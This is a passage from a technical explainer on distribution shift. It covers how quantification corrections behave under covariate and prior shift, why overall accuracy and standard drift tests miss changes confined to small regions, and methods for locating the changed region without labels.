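One explanation for the improvement is that two errors partly cancel. CC and PCC tend to overestimate the share of positives when positives become rare. In this experiment, the remaining positives are then mostly electronics reviews, which the classifier misses more often because it saw fewer of them in training, so the count falls towards the true value. When positives become common, CC and PCC tend to underestimate their share, but the additional positives are book reviews, which the classifier recognises more easily, so the count rises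 towards the true value.

González and colleagues attribute this improvement to luck, and the arithmetic supports them. They varied only the category whose positives were more familiar to the classifier. If they had added positive electronics reviews instead, plain counting would probably have become worse, as in the last row of the table. The experiment is good evidence that the corrections can fail, but it gives little reason to go back to plain counting.

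The experiment also tests more than covariate shift. Selecting reviews by label changed the inputs, the class proportions and, because the classes overlap, P(y | x). Two-thirds of the book reviews in the training set are positive, but none are at the lowest setting, so a book review with ambiguous wording goes from probably positive to certainly negative.

### When both classes shift together

Unlike the other corrections, PCC assumes that s(x) equals P(y = 1 | x) and that this probability stays the same. Under these assumptions, the average of s(x) over the target inputs is exactly the new proportion of positives, however the input distribution has changed. In theory, PCC therefore suits covariate shift, while the adjusting methods suit prior probability shift.

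The experiment that González and colleagues call global supports this. They varied the ratio of book to electronics reviews and, separately, the proportion of positive reviews, which they kept equal in the two categories. The table shows average errors in percentage points for classifiers trained on reviews that were half positive.

| Training reviews → target reviews | Positives in target | CC | PCC | PACC | SLD |
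|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix of categories | 50% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Books → electronics | 50% | 7.0 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Electronics → books | 50% | 10.7 | 6.5 | 10.9 | 20.0 |
| Same mix of categories | 75% | 6.8 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Books → electronics | 75% | 6.6 | 10.7 | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| Electronics → books | 75% | 23.1 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 23.6 |

When half the target reviews are positive, only the shares of the two categories change. This is covariate shift in the strict sense, and PCC is the most accurate method in every row. SLD is off by 20 points in the worst case, even though the proportion of positives hasn't changed. When that proportion changes too, PCC is no longer the most accurate. If the share of books differs by 40 points and 75% of the target reviews are positive, PCC is off by more than 10 points and SLD by about 2.

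PCC is not exact even in the first three rows, because s(x) is only an estimate. This estimate may also be right on average but wrong in each region. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.7 to equal numbers of book and electronics reviews, and 80% of those book reviews and 60% of those electronics reviews are positive. The score is correct on average across the source data, but if only those electronics reviews remain, PCC overestimates their proportion of positives by 10 percentage points.

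The choice between PCC and SLD depends on the type of shift, but González and colleagues say that no general method reliably identifies the type.

### Later tests and corrections

The 2024 LeQua competition included a task with the same two categories of reviews, which the organisers describe in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Learning to Quantify* (Bunse, González and colleagues, 2024). The training set was 90% book reviews, and the 5,000 test samples varied in both their mix of categories and their proportion of positives. SLD had an average error of 2.0 points, against 8.3 for CC and 10.7 for PCC. Lotz and Bunse won with the same likelihood method they used in the tasks on prior probability shift, without correcting for covariate shift (*Lamarr at LeQua2024*, 2024).

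The adjusting methods did well here, but the task hardly tested them on local shift. Positive and negative reviews had the same mix of categories, so no subclass grew within one class alone. The organisers also suspect that their numerical representation of the reviews captured sentiment and hid the topic. SLD's error was nearly the same, 2.1 points, in the task where the mix of categories did not vary.

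Research on this task still concentrates on prior probability shift, as *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes. One newer approach starts from calibration, which adjusts scores so that, for example, 70% of the inputs with a score of 0.7 are positive. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction under Dataset Shift* (Moreo, 2025) proves that a perfect method for calibrating scores on target data would also give perfect class proportions, because the average of the calibrated scores would equal the proportion of positives. Moreo therefore uses calibration methods for covariate shift to estimate proportions. The tests gradually replace reviews from one website with reviews from another. All three review collections are half positive, so these tests resemble the case in which PCC already does well.

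Damke and Hüllermeier correct the adjusted count itself. They replace the source detection rate with a weighted one, in which each positive source example counts in proportion to its density ratio w(x):

weighted tpr = (sum of w(x) over detected positives) / (sum of w(x) over all positives).

They treat the false positive rate the same way, and extend the idea to KDEy, a relative of DyS that uses smooth curves instead of histograms. Their data are networks of documents or products, and each shifted test set comes from one neighbourhood of a network, so the inputs change but the labels do not. They give more weight to training examples near the test set. On one citation network, with a graph neural network as the classifier and test sets gathered by random walks, this weighting lowered KDEy's average error per class from 4.1 to 3.7 points. Weights that could exclude distant examples raised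 the error to 4.3 points, because too few examples were left. On PubMed, another citation network, KDEy had an error of 7.6 points with the better of these weightings, compared with 5.7 for plain PCC.

In the worked example, the success of the correction depends on how finely the weights distinguish between reviews. If they separate positive book reviews, which are absent from the target, from the rest, the weighted tpr is 60% and the adjusted count is exactly 25%. If they depend only on the category, book reviews get a weight of 0.5 and electronics reviews 1.5, because books fall from half of all reviews to a quarter. The weighted tpr is then 72% and the adjusted count is 20.2%, which corrects only about a third of the shortfall.

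## Why do overall accuracy and standard drift tests miss it?

Teams usually monitor a classifier by tracking its overall accuracy, if correct labels are available, and by running a statistical test that compares new inputs with the source data. Both methods pool all the inputs, so the unchanged majority can mask a change in a small region.

### How far the overall error can move

The rise in error under covariate shift, ∫ r(x) (Q(x) − P(x)) dx, is largest if the classifier is always wrong where Q exceeds P and always right where Q is below P. The integral then equals the total amount by which Q exceeds P, which is the total variation distance (TV). The same reasoning applies to a fall in error, so

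|change in error| ≤ TV(P, Q).

If r(x) only ranges from 2% to 62%, the limit is 0.6 times that distance, because only differences in r(x) matter.

If a shift only moves inputs around within a region S, that distance is at most the share of inputs in S. If S holds 2% of inputs, overall error can't change by more than 2 percentage points, even if the classifier goes from always right to always wrong there. If S grows from a share p of inputs to a share q, and the mix of inputs inside it stays the same, overall error can change by at most q − p.

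Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of inputs, both inside the region S and outside it. S holds 2% of all inputs, a mix of easy ones, which the classifier gets wrong 2% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets wrong 62% of the time. The hard inputs then grow from 5% of S to about 97%. Accuracy inside S falls from 95% to 40%, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.02 × 55 = 1.1 points, to 93.9%.

In a random sample of 1,000 labelled inputs, this fall in accuracy adds about 11 errors to the usual 50. The error count has a standard deviation of about 7, so 11 more errors would not look unusual. The team needs about 2,600 labelled inputs to detect the fall with 80% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the team knew to check region S, five labelled inputs from that region would be enough. The probability of two or more errors on those five inputs is 2% before the shift and 91% after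 it.

### Two-sample tests

Labels often arrive late or not at all, so many monitoring systems compare old and new inputs instead of measuring accuracy. The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is that both samples come from the same distribution, P = Q. The test measures the difference between the samples as a single number, then computes the probability of getting a number at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. If this probability, the p-value, is below a chosen significance level, usually 5%, the test rejects the null hypothesis. The significance level therefore caps the rate of false alarms. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real difference.

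Three kinds of test are common in drift monitoring.

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one feature at a time and finds the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. With many features, a team must correct for the number of tests. If it runs 32 tests at an overall level of 5%, the usual Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.16% in at least one of them.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The kernel represents each input by its similarities to all other possible inputs, and MMD is the distance between the average representation of the old data and that of the new data.
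- A classifier two-sample test trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label the old inputs 0 and the new ones 1, shuffle them, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, that accuracy should stay near 50%.

All three lose sensitivity when only a few inputs change. Suppose that a fraction e of the inputs is replaced by inputs from another distribution, G, so that

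Q = (1 − e) P + e G, and therefore Q − P = e (G − P).

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap and the MMD are then e times what they would be if G had replaced everything. If e is 2%, they are a fiftieth of that size. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) uses this model to study kernel tests when the replaced fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the total number of inputs. At that rate, detecting a fraction half as large takes four times as many inputs.

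For the classifier test, the total variation distance is at most e, so the best possible classifier is right at most 50% + e/2 of the time. Let ε be the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50%, n the number of held-out inputs and α the significance level. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive the approximate power

Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Setting the power to 80% and α to 5% gives the sample sizes in the table.

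| Fraction of inputs replaced | Best possible accuracy | Held-out inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | about 62,000 |
| 2% | 51% | about 15,500 |
| 10% | 55% | about 620 |
| 50% | 75% | about 23 |

These figures count old and new inputs together, leave out the inputs needed for training, and assume training finds the best possible classifier. In practice the test needs more inputs, because at e = 2% only one new input in fifty carries any information about the change. *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2022) avoids separate training and test sets by having the classifier predict each input before training on it. This saves data, but the classifier's accuracy is still limited to 51%.

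Continuous monitoring can reduce power further. Cobb and Van Looveren (2023) point out in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* that successive tests on a sliding window reuse almost all the same data. If a team keeps the threshold it would use for a single test, the detector can raise false alarms orders of magnitude less often than the team allowed for, and so miss changes it would have caught at the intended false-alarm rate.

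### When the region is known, or used to be empty

The classifier test needs so many inputs partly because it scores every input, and 98% of them add only noise. A team that already suspects a region can count the inputs in it instead. In the clinic example, the share of patients with the rare disease rises from 2% to 6%, so the best classifier reaches 52% accuracy and the test needs about 3,900 held-out inputs for 80% power. If the clinic knows the old share, it can get the same power by counting how many of about 130 new patients have the disease.

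If the source distribution never produces inputs in S, a single input from S shows that the distribution has changed. When 2% of new inputs fall in S, a sample of 80 contains at least one of them with 80% probability. But it is hard to know that S really was empty, because a source sample can miss a rare kind of input, which may then turn up later without any shift.

*Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) shows that how quickly detection improves with more data depends on how well separated the new inputs are from the old ones. It varied the training set size n from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples and measured the smallest contaminated fraction of a sample that its density ratio test could detect. When contamination was easy to recognise, that fraction shrank almost in proportion to 1/n, so detecting half the fraction took about twice as much data. At intermediate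 difficulty, it shrank more slowly, roughly as n^(−0.76).

Without a suspected region, one has to search many candidate regions and allow for chance findings, which loses some of the sensitivity gained by testing a single suspected region. The next section covers methods for this search.

### Tests on images

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an early comparison of drift tests, showed that detection depends on the share of images affected. It altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images in two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. Most of the shifts added noise, rotated or moved the images, or made small changes designed to fool a classifier. Others removed images of one class, so the experiments also cover changes in class proportions. The table gives the fraction of shifts detected by the best method, which applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov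 tests to the class probabilities from an image classifier.

| Share affected | 100 test images | 1,000 test images | 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

When the shift affected 10% of the images, tests on 1,000 images detected it about as often as tests on 100 images did when it affected half. These detection rates are averages over strong and weak shifts, which explains why they stayed below 100% even with 10,000 images, all of them altered. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that outlier detection might work better when only 10% of the images are affected.

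Outlier detection can help when the new inputs are of an unfamiliar kind, but not when a familiar group becomes more common. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) make this point about eye screening in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. If a hospital serves mostly one group of patients, each image still looks like images in the source data. They used 130,486 retinal images and simulated shifts by restricting the target data to one group. Classifier tests did best overall, but in the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues they had performed badly with up to 100 images and caught up with larger samples.

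Shifts to groups that were rare in the source data were easier to detect. With 500 test images, the classifier test needed only 100 training images to detect every shift to White patients, who made up 11% of the source data. It needed about 2,000 to detect nearly every shift to Latin American patients, who made up 69%. Koch and colleagues suggest that a shift to a rare group resembles the arrival of unfamiliar images. A simpler reason is that these shifts are larger. If only one group remains, the total variation distance in group membership is 1 minus that group's old share, which is 89 percentage points for White patients and 31 for Latin American patients.

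Detection also depends on how visible the shift is in the images. A human expert cannot see a patient's sex in a retinal image, and when the share of female patients rose from 60% in the source data to 100% in the target data, the classifier test needed 30,000 training images to detect the shift 79% of the time. But when the target data contained only images of a quality too poor to appear in the source data, 100 training images and about 50 test images from each distribution were enough to detect that shift.

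Hospital data show similar limits when only part of the population changes. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached a Canadian hospital group. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and averaged it over the pathologies. This average stayed nearly flat through the first wave, while a test on images and model outputs detected the drift after a delay. The paper uses "drift" for changes in inputs, labels or both, and the new disease may well have changed both.

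Kore and colleagues then deliberately changed the mix of patients. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it found no significant difference for any size of shift they tried. The test could detect a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase for patients over 65. The rarity of a group does not fully explain these differences, because inpatients were the largest class of patient, yet changes in their share were easier to detect than changes in the share of outpatients.

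Newer tests need fewer inputs when the whole sample has shifted. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) presents a test that measures how often specially trained classifiers disagree on the new data. It outperformed earlier methods with as few as ten test examples. No test can do this when the shift affects only 2% of inputs, because 82% of samples of ten would contain nothing from the changed part. Even when every input has shifted, results depend on the test. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) replaced all inputs with aerial photographs from another collection in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. One standard test detected the change consistently from windows of 16 images, while another had a low detection rate at that size and improved with larger windows.

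### Detectors that watch errors

Jang and colleagues note that monitoring errors is easier than monitoring inputs because each prediction is either right or wrong. But the overall error rate still dilutes a local change. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) measures how large a subgroup must be before common detectors register a change in it.

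The benchmark uses data from the Agrawal generator, a program that generates loan applicants with nine attributes, such as salary, age and house value, and applies one of ten rules to approve or reject them. It picks a random subgroup, for instance applicants in a certain range of ages and salaries, and gradually switches that subgroup to a different rule. The subgroups ranged from 1% to 100% of applicants. Each size had 100 runs, half of them without drift. In each run, a small decision tree learned from 10,000 applicants and then classified 200 batches of 1,000.

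Giobergia and colleagues compared four detectors. DDM raises an alarm when the error rate climbs well above its earlier level. EDDM tracks the number of predictions between errors, which falls as errors become more frequent. HDDM compares older and newer averages, using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how far they could differ by chance. FHDDM applies the same inequality to short windows.

All four drift detectors were nearly perfect when the subgroup held about 10% of applicants or more, and none was satisfactory below that. The false alarm rate hardly depended on subgroup size, so the failures were missed drifts. DDM needed the smallest subgroup to start working, and EDDM needed the largest. In one example, accuracy fell to zero in a subgroup with 2% of applicants, while overall accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points.

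This benchmark changes the labels but keeps the applicants the same, so it tests concept shift. The same dilution occurs under covariate shift because the detectors use only whether each prediction is right or wrong. If nothing changes outside S and its share of the inputs is fixed, the overall error changes by that share times the change in error inside S, whether the inputs or the labels changed. A test on inputs alone would detect no shift in this benchmark, however large the subgroup.

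Dilution only partly explains the 10% threshold. If overall accuracy starts at 85%, chance alone produces a difference of about 0.2 points between the first 50,000 predictions and the last 50,000, so a fall of 2 points would stand out. But the detectors respond to changes as they happen, and here the drift was spread over about 100 batches. Some runs were also harder than the 2% example, because two randomly chosen rules can agree on many applicants. The result is strong evidence about these four detectors, but a slower comparison of longer periods could detect drift in smaller subgroups.

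Aguiar and Cano compared nine error-based detectors on 2,760 artificial streams. They define locality by what happens to a class, not by a region's share, and their drifts can change inputs and labels together. The table gives recall, the fraction of drifts that a detector signalled within the allowed time, for three of the detectors. ADWIN compares the averages of older and newer parts of a window whose length adjusts automatically, and Page–Hinkley adds up deviations from the past average.

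| Drift | ADWIN | Page–Hinkley | HDDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class, local | 22% | 64% | 67% |
| One class, global | 39% | 76% | 69% |
| Several classes, local | 30% | 71% | 81% |
| Several classes, global | 43% | 76% | 79% |

Aguiar and Cano rank local drift in a single class as the hardest to detect. The results for ADWIN and Page–Hinkley fit that ranking, but for HDDM the number of affected classes mattered much more than whether the drift was local. When drift affected one class, three of the nine detectors had slightly lower recall for global drift than for local drift.

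Recall alone is misleading here because most alarms were false, and a detector that raises alarms almost constantly will catch local drift without being useful. For local drift in one class, only about one in 20 alarms from ADWIN or Page–Hinkley was correct. EDDM detected 97% of those drifts, but it also raised an average of almost 63,000 alarms on streams without any drift.

### Does a small average effect deserve an alarm?

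Arguably, standard methods are right to ignore such shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should alert people only when performance drops by more than an agreed tolerance, because unnecessary alarms cause delays and raise costs. Their method computes an upper bound on the source error and a lower bound on the error after deployment, updating the lower bound as labels arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The probability of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however long the monitoring continues. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise defines harm as an excessive rise in average risk.

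Tests of inputs raise many alarms that are weak evidence of harm. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) applied 30 kinds of image change, such as blur and altered brightness, to chest X-rays and monitored two public classifiers. A test on a compressed version of the classifiers' internal features raised an alarm for 97% of the changes, compared with 52% for a test on the classifiers' outputs. The test on internal features also raised an alarm in all six cases where the researchers had altered those features without changing any output.

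Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a skin-lesion classifier whose patients' ages vary with the time of day. A strict test of equality would keep detecting this harmless pattern, and staff who have to respond to every alarm may stop taking them seriously. Cobb and Van Looveren therefore want users to specify which changes the detector should ignore, such as changes in the distribution of ages. That works if the classifier is about equally accurate at all ages. If it is much less accurate for one age group, ignoring age changes would hide a harmful local shift toward that group.

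A tolerance on average accuracy is reasonable when all errors do about the same harm and only their total matters. If a shop sorts 10,000 reviews a month, a 1.1-point drop in accuracy puts 110 more reviews in the wrong folder, and it hardly matters which ones. A shift that leaves r(x) low throughout the region deserves even less attention.

A small fall in overall accuracy matters more when the errors fall on the same people. In a clinic with 10,000 patients, a fall of 1.1 points could mean 110 more wrong diagnoses among just 200 patients, who now get a wrong answer 60% of the time. If the monitor tolerates a 5-point rise in overall error, a shift confined to less than 5% of inputs can never push the true error past that threshold, even if the classifier gets every one of those inputs wrong. If the region with 40% accuracy later grows from 2% to 10% of inputs, overall accuracy falls to 89.5%,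 but by then many people have received wrong answers.

A lower tolerance on overall accuracy would catch some of these cases, but it would also raise alarms for small, harmless changes elsewhere. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas works with any bounded loss, so a clinic could give more weight to errors on patients with the rare disease, or monitor those patients separately. The clinic would have to choose the group in advance and obtain labels for it.

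## How is the changed region found without labels?

A clinic that does not know which group of patients to watch can search for it without diagnoses, because it already knows whether each patient arrived before or after a given date. Almost every method pools the old and new inputs, estimates the probability m(x) that an input at x is new, and searches for regions where m(x) differs from the overall proportion of new inputs. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, that proportion is ½, and in the clinic example m(x) is 0.75 for patients with the rare disease and 0.49 for everyone else.

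*Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (Kim, Lee and Lei, 2018) explains why m(x) is easier to work with than the densities. Density estimates get worse as the number of features grows, and the density ratio w has no finite value where no old inputs occur. In contrast, any regression method can estimate m(x), and the squared difference between m(x) and the overall proportion lies between 0 and 1. The methods differ mainly in which inputs they group together to estimate m(x).

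### Cells and neighbours

The simplest approach divides the input space into fixed cells. A kdq-tree repeatedly cuts the space in two along one feature at a time, while k-means assigns each input to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. The analyst counts the old and new inputs in each cell. If nothing has changed and both periods have equally many inputs, the number of new inputs in a cell behaves like the number of heads in fair coin tosses. A cell with 65 new inputs out of 100 would be surprising, because a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven only about 0.35% of the time.

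The boundaries of these cells don't depend on where the change is. Suppose one cell contains all the clinic's patients with the rare disease plus four times as many others, and held 10% of patients before the change. About 58% of the pooled patients in it are new, compared with 75% in a cell that fits the disease group exactly. For 80% power at a 5% significance level, the test needs about 255 pooled patients in the larger cell but only about 23 in the exact one. The larger cell collects patients three times as fast, so the total sample needed rises by a smaller factor, from about 575 patients to 2,150. Smaller cells would fit better, but splitting each of 20 features in two already produces over a million cells.

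Nearest-neighbour methods centre a group on each input instead. One uses the local drift degree, which *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) describes as a discrepancy in the regional density of the data. With windows of equal size, the ratio of new to old neighbours estimates w, so 30 new and 10 old neighbours suggest that w is about 3. The neighbourhoods are wider where data are sparser. If the changed group has only ten members in the sample, a neighbourhood of 40 includes at least 30 inputs from outside the group, which dilutes the change again.

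### A test at every point

Kim and colleagues use a permutation test to decide which differences are larger than chance would produce.

1. Train a regression model to predict whether an input is new, and calculate the squared difference between m(x) and the overall proportion at each test point.
2. Shuffle the marks "old" and "new" among the inputs, retrain the model and calculate the differences again.
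3. Repeat the shuffle B times. The p-value at a test point is (1 + the number of shuffles that gave a larger difference) / (B + 1).
4. Correct the p-values for the number of test points and report the points that remain significant.

With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 test points at the 5% level requires at least 19,999 shuffles. For large samples and some regression methods, Kim and colleagues derive a chi-squared approximation that needs no shuffles. In one simulation, they arranged 16 clusters of points in a checkerboard, with one distribution on the black squares and the other on the white. With 2,000 points from each distribution, the test found most of the differences.

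The two samples need not come from different times. Freeman, Kim and Lee (2017), in *Local Two-Sample Testing*, used seven measures of shape to compare galaxies photographed by the Hubble Space Telescope. They trained a random forest to separate the heaviest quarter of 1,787 galaxies from the lightest quarter, then tested for a difference at the shape values of 700 other galaxies. Heavy galaxies were significantly over-represented at 108 of these points and light ones at 169. In a separate comparison of high and low rates of star formation, high rates dominated at 313 points and low rates at 214.

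A significant result describes a galaxy's neighbourhood, so a galaxy in a region of mostly high-mass galaxies may itself have low mass. The regions made astronomical sense, because galaxies in regions dominated by low star formation had more concentrated light and less disturbed shapes. But the star-formation comparison flagged three-quarters of the test points, so it is weak evidence that the method can find a region with 2% of the data.

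Landa, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Two-Sample Testing over Graphs and Point-Clouds by Random-Walk Distributions*, object that a significant result at x does not prove that the two densities differ at x. The shuffles simulate no change anywhere, but the estimate at x also depends on the inputs around it, so a change nearby can make the result at x significant. The regression model determines how far away those inputs can be, and the analyst usually can't see that distance.

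Their own method makes the neighbourhood explicit. They build a graph that links similar inputs, then consider a random walk along the links from one of them. After one step the walk is still close to its start, and after many steps it could be anywhere in that connected part of the graph. The probability of being at input i after t steps becomes the weight uᵢ of that input, so t controls the size of the neighbourhood. Let zᵢ be 1 for a new input and 0 for an old one, and let p be the overall proportion of new inputs. The test statistic is

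Σ uᵢ(zᵢ − p) / √(Σ uᵢ²),

and with M neighbourhoods it is significant at level α if it exceeds √(½ ln(M/α)).

If 100 inputs have equal weight and p is ½, a single neighbourhood must be at least 62% new to be significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 neighbourhoods, the requirement rises to 72%. This guarantee holds for any sample size and needs no assumption about how smooth the densities are, but the analyst must choose the neighbourhoods from the inputs alone, without looking at which are new. A significant result means that new inputs are over-represented on average across the neighbourhood, but not necessarily at every point in it. Landa and colleagues applied the method to arsenic in wells across the United States and to gene activity in single cells from melanoma patients.

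### Trees that predict the period

Neighbourhoods chosen without using the period each input comes from (before or after the change) can match the changed region poorly. A decision tree trained to predict the period splits the input space where old and new inputs differ. In *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder and colleagues get the date of the change from a drift detector and score each input with a model trained on all the others, so that no model can memorise the period of the input it scores.

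A gradual or recurring change may have no single date that separates before from after. Drift segmentation can be used for such cases. It trains a model, such as a tree, to predict an input's arrival time and the powers of that time. Inputs in the same segment share the same pattern of arrival times. Reviews of garden furniture that arrive every spring could then form a separate segment, even though comparing one full year with the next would show no change.

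Memorisation is a serious risk with flexible models. Kim and colleagues found that random forests typically classified their own training data perfectly even when both samples came from the same distribution. A tree that keeps splitting can also produce a leaf with ten new inputs and no old ones in a region where nothing has changed. A test that ignores how the leaf was found would give it a p-value of 0.2%, which is misleading because the tree's splits were chosen to separate new inputs from old ones. A valid test therefore needs inputs that were not used to choose the region.

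### The cost of searching

Holding out data for testing can make a change undetectable when the sample is small. Suppose an analyst has 60 old and 60 new inputs, grows a tree with eight leaves on half of them and tests on the other half. Each leaf then receives seven or eight test inputs. Even if all eight in one leaf are new, the two-sided p-value is 0.8%, above the 0.6% threshold that a Bonferroni correction for eight leaves sets, so no leaf of that size can pass the test.

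Testing more regions requires more data. Suppose 60% of the pooled inputs in a region are new, and the analyst wants 80% power from a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the analyst tests only this region, it must contain about 153 inputs. If it is one of 1,000 candidates, the Bonferroni correction raises that to about 556, or 3.6 times as many. The requirement then grows slowly, to about 950 inputs for a million candidates. Dividing the data among the regions increases the total far more, because 1,000 equal cells with 556 inputs each require 556,000 inputs.

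The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false findings among the flagged regions, rather than the chance of even one false finding. With 1,000 tests at the 5% level, it finds the largest j for which the jth smallest p-value is at most j × 0.005%, then flags the regions with the j smallest p-values. If 100 regions have clearly changed, each needs a p-value of at most about 0.5%, but if only one has changed, it needs 0.005%, the same as under Bonferroni. The procedure therefore helps least when the change is confined to one small region, unless many of the test points fall inside it.

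### The conformal method

*Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, by Hinder and colleagues, uses conformal prediction to decide whether each input is drifting, instead of running separate tests on separate groups. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible classes, calibrated so that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Here the classes are "before" and "after" the change. If the method can exclude one of them for an input, it counts the input as drifting.

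1. From the n pooled inputs, draw n at random with replacement. This leaves out about 37% of them.
2. Train a classifier on the drawn inputs to predict the period.
3. For each left-out input x and each period c, look up the classifier's score for c at x. Compare it with the scores for c of the other left-out inputs that really came from c. The p-value for c is (1 + the number of those inputs that score no higher than x) / (1 + the number of those inputs).
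4. Keep the smaller of the two p-values.
5. Repeat the first four steps many times and take the median p-value for each input. A low median marks the input as drifting.

Suppose 22 of the other left-out inputs come from before the change, and all of them score higher for "before" than x does. The p-value of x for "before" is then 1/23, or 4.3%. Because the left-out inputs only have to calibrate a single score, a small set is enough, and more data can go into training. The method also works with any classifier that produces scores, whereas a test on groups needs a model, such as a tree, that divides the inputs into groups.

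Hinder and colleagues compared the method with kdq-trees, the nearest-neighbour method LDD-DIS, and their own earlier methods based on trees and forests. They used three streams of images and ran each experiment 500 times. They scored the methods by AUROC, with the drifting images as the positive cases.

Two of the streams came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and NINCO, a set of photographs of objects. In each run, one randomly chosen class appeared in both periods, another only before the change and a third only after it. Each period had 60 images, and 10 of the 120 were drifting. On both streams, the conformal method did best when its classifier was a small neural network. With decision trees, it beat the earlier tree-based permutation test on NINCO but did comparatively badly on Fashion-MNIST.

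The third stream, which is more subtle, contains ten classes of photographs, one of them a fish called the tench. Hinder and colleagues sorted the tench by whether the head points left or right, then used one direction before the change and the other after it. If the number of tench is the same in both periods, this is local covariate shift in its first form, because the inputs change only within the region of tench. Each period had 250 images, and 98 of the 500 were tench. The conformal method did best with decision trees, but the earlier method with trees beat the conformal method with a neural network, so the choice of classifier mattered as much as the conformal step.

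With fewer photographs of tench, a kind of fish, no method did better than guessing. Flat boundaries in the numerical representation of the images could separate fish facing left, fish facing right and everything else, but the methods had too few examples to find them, even though tench made up a fifth of the images. A region with 2% of the inputs would have contributed ten images out of 500.

In all three streams, each drifting kind of image occurs in only one period, so w is zero or infinite there. The experiments do not cover harder cases, such as a group that grows from 2% to 6% of inputs. AUROC measures only the ranking, not whether a threshold of 5% keeps false alarms at 5%. With 60 images per period, about 22 from each are left out at a time, so no p-value can fall much below 4%. A Bonferroni correction for 120 images would require 0.04%. At that sample size, the method can suggest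 which images to inspect first, but it cannot establish that any particular image has drifted.

### Locating changes in road tests

Lu and colleagues first run a classifier two-sample test, which trains a classifier to tell two samples of driving scenarios apart after a neural network has turned each scenario into 64 numbers. They search for local regions only if a lower confidence bound on this classifier's accuracy is between 51% and 60%. The change is hard to distinguish from noise if the bound is below that range, and if it is above, so many neighbourhoods differ that a list of regions would explain little.

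The local stage averages the classifier's scores over the k nearest neighbours of each held-out scenario. If nothing has changed nearby, this average should be close to ½. It also counts how many of the k neighbours come from the later period and tests the count against k tosses of a fair coin. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, it ranks the significant neighbourhoods by how far their average score is from ½. It accepts the top-ranked neighbourhood as a region, discards candidates centred close to it and continues down the list. It sets aside neighbourhoods that contain almost no scenarios from one of the periods, because reweighting cannot correct for those.

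They first tried the method on samples of 20,000 single numbers. In the localised case, a narrow cluster of values around 2 replaced 10% of the later sample. No classifier could then tell the earlier sample from the later one with more than 55% accuracy. Theirs reached 53.1%, compared with 49.9% when nothing had changed. The local stage found a region around the added cluster.

As in the clinic example, the growth of one group made everything else rarer, so the share of new inputs among the other values fell from 50% to about 47%. Detecting this drop with 80% power takes about 2,200 neighbours, so a smaller neighbourhood will usually miss it. The neighbourhood size therefore acts as an implicit tolerance. With far more data and larger neighbourhoods, the same test would flag the entire range.

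The real data were about 177,000 recordings of cut-ins, each 10 to 15 seconds long. Lu and colleagues compared only recordings made with the same version of the driving software. The classifier distinguished recordings from different weeks in the same area with 53.4% accuracy, so they ran a local search. It distinguished recordings from different areas in the same week with 66.5% accuracy, which is above the range for local analysis.

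The search found three kinds of change between weeks. Cut-ins by large vehicles were more common in the first period, and U-turns were more common in the second. Temporary construction also made the test car slow down, and other cars then cut in. Lu and colleagues identified these changes by looking at example scenarios from each region. The explanations are plausible, but without an independent record of what changed, there is no way to tell which changes the search missed.

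### Showing the region to people

After a region is flagged, someone still has to work out what its data points have in common. *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* tested a display for this purpose with 60 participants. The display shows old images on the left and new ones on the right, with the most suspicious images at the top of each side. In one version, users select a suspicious image and see its neighbours from both sets. In the other, they select a cluster of new images and see it next to similar old ones.

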